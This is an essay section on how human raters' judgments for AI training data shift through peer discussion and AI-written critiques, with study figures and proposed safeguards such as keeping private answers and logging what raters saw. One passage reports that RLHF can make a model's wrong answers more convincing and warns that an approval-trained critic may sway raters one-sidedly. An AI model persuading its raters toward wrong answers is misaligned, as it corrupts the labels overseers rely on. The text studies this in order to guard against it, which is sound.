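To keep the two questions separate, a developer should save the instructions, training materials and question wording with every answer. It could also ask a group of untrained raters to judge the same clips, to measure how much the training changed judgments. That comparison can't show which way of judging is better, so someone still has to decide which question the raters should be answering.

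### Raters who persuade each other

Other people can supply a fact that the rater missed, which is often the best reason to revise. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were not obvious. For instance, national officials counted as having lived in their country, but working in a place wasn't enough. Workers answered, wrote down their reasons, read someone else's argument for the opposite answer, and could then switch.

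Workers who went through all the steps ended up 71% accurate, compared with 59% for a separate group that only answered. But the first group was already 66% accurate before reading the opposing arguments and reconsidering, so more than half of its advantage did not come from revising. Having to justify their answers may have made these workers more careful.

Arguments can also mislead people. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as fixed a wrong one because of a good argument. In another experiment, workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers. About the same share of changes led to the right answer in both cases, so the researchers' more persuasive arguments didn't make workers noticeably better at choosing when to switch.

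Drapeau and colleagues got better results from workers whose written reasons scored as more complex on a readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% when they reconsidered. The formula is a rather odd way to choose raters, since long sentences don't guarantee good reasoning. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tried the same filter in pilot tests for *Cicero*, but it had little effect and excluded many workers. They trained people to recognise good arguments instead.

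Chen and colleagues also replaced the single written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On the same kind of sentences, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when workers read one argument and reconsidered alone. On a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people took part. The chats about sentences took each worker almost four minutes on average, compared with 14 seconds for reconsidering alone.

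The team also read the transcripts to find out why people changed their answers. For the sentences, they attributed 79% of changes to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement about what something in the question meant.

Both tasks had right answers, which gave the better-informed worker an advantage. A rater who knows about the ibuprofen interaction has the same advantage, because the other person can look it up. But in an argument over which limerick is funnier, the more fluent or stubborn rater may win. People may also concede without being persuaded. In their reply to the ICML reviewers, Shah and Zhou noted that workers are biased towards copying a reference because it is easy, and cited several psychological studies of this.

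Whether raters were persuaded or gave in, their answers are no longer independent. When two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree without consulting each other, they are right 94% of the time. If the second copies the first, their shared answer is right only 80% of the time. A developer who treats the copied answer as independent will train on a soft label of 0.94 instead of 0.80.

The main safeguard is to collect and keep every rater's private answer before anyone sees another's. The developer can then measure how much discussion changed the group's answers, and use the private answers to study how opinions differ. But raters may put less effort into a first answer if they know they will get help later.

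Raters' private answers also become less independent over time. In Kobayashi and colleagues' bird-matching study, workers who had repeatedly seen good workers' answers did better on later tests without help, while those who had only reconsidered alone didn't improve. In Cicero, some workers repeated arguments they had picked up in earlier discussions. Such learning helps when the lesson is right, but a mistaken rule can spread the same way. A developer who needs independent opinions should keep a few raters out of all discussions.

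### An AI that argues one side

An AI critic can point out a missing kidney warning faster than another rater can. Han and colleagues tested a similar kind of help in a small transcription task, offering workers a few key words from automatic speech recognition as hints. Workers completed 75% of the clips when hints were available and 58% in the ordinary version. But the researchers chose the hints to be useful, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI's suggestion is wrong.

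Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make a model's errors more convincing, so persuasive but wrong suggestions are a serious concern. A model trained to win approval for its answers may also become good at winning approval for its critiques.

A single AI critic can also argue for the same side to every rater. Suppose 1,000 labels are evenly divided between friendly and cautious replies, and a critic that favours caution objects only to the 500 friendly choices. In MicroTalk, raters switched 20% of the time after reading other workers' arguments and 46% of the time after reading the researchers' arguments. At those rates, 600 and 730 labels respectively would end up favouring caution. If the developer then trains the next critic on these labels, that critic may favour caution even more strongly.

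Asking the critic to argue for both replies would remove the one-sidedness, but the arguments might then no longer help raters. In early versions of MicroTalk, workers who saw arguments for both answers before choosing were no more likely to choose the right one. A neutral summary shown after the first answer, as in PrivacyAlign, can't influence that answer, but it can still bias the revised one by leaving something out.

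A developer can measure whether raters follow good critiques more often than bad ones. Suppose a pharmacist has identified the better reply in 300 medical pairs, and raters have judged 80% of them correctly. The raters then see the pairs again, randomly split into 100 with no critique, 100 with a critique supporting the better reply, and 100 with a critique supporting the worse reply. Each group starts with about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If the good critiques correct 12 of the 20 wrong answers and the bad ones overturn only 8 of the 80 right answers, raters can usually tell good critiques from bad. If the bad critiques overturn 48 of the 80, raters switch 60% of the time when either kind of critique contradicts them, so they are following whatever they read.

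The group without critiques shows how many answers raters would have changed anyway. Its raters should not have worked with the critic before, because raters who have may have learned to anticipate its objections. The test works only where someone can establish which reply is better, so it can't show whether a critic's preferences about jokes are making raters' judgments worse.

For every revision, the developer should record what the rater saw between the original and revised answers, including the full text of any critique and any messages from colleagues or designers, along with the version of the model that wrote the critique. If a critic later turns out to be biased, the developer can find the affected labels and restore the raters' original answers. The record would miss anything outside the developer's interface, such as a chatbot the rater had open in another window.
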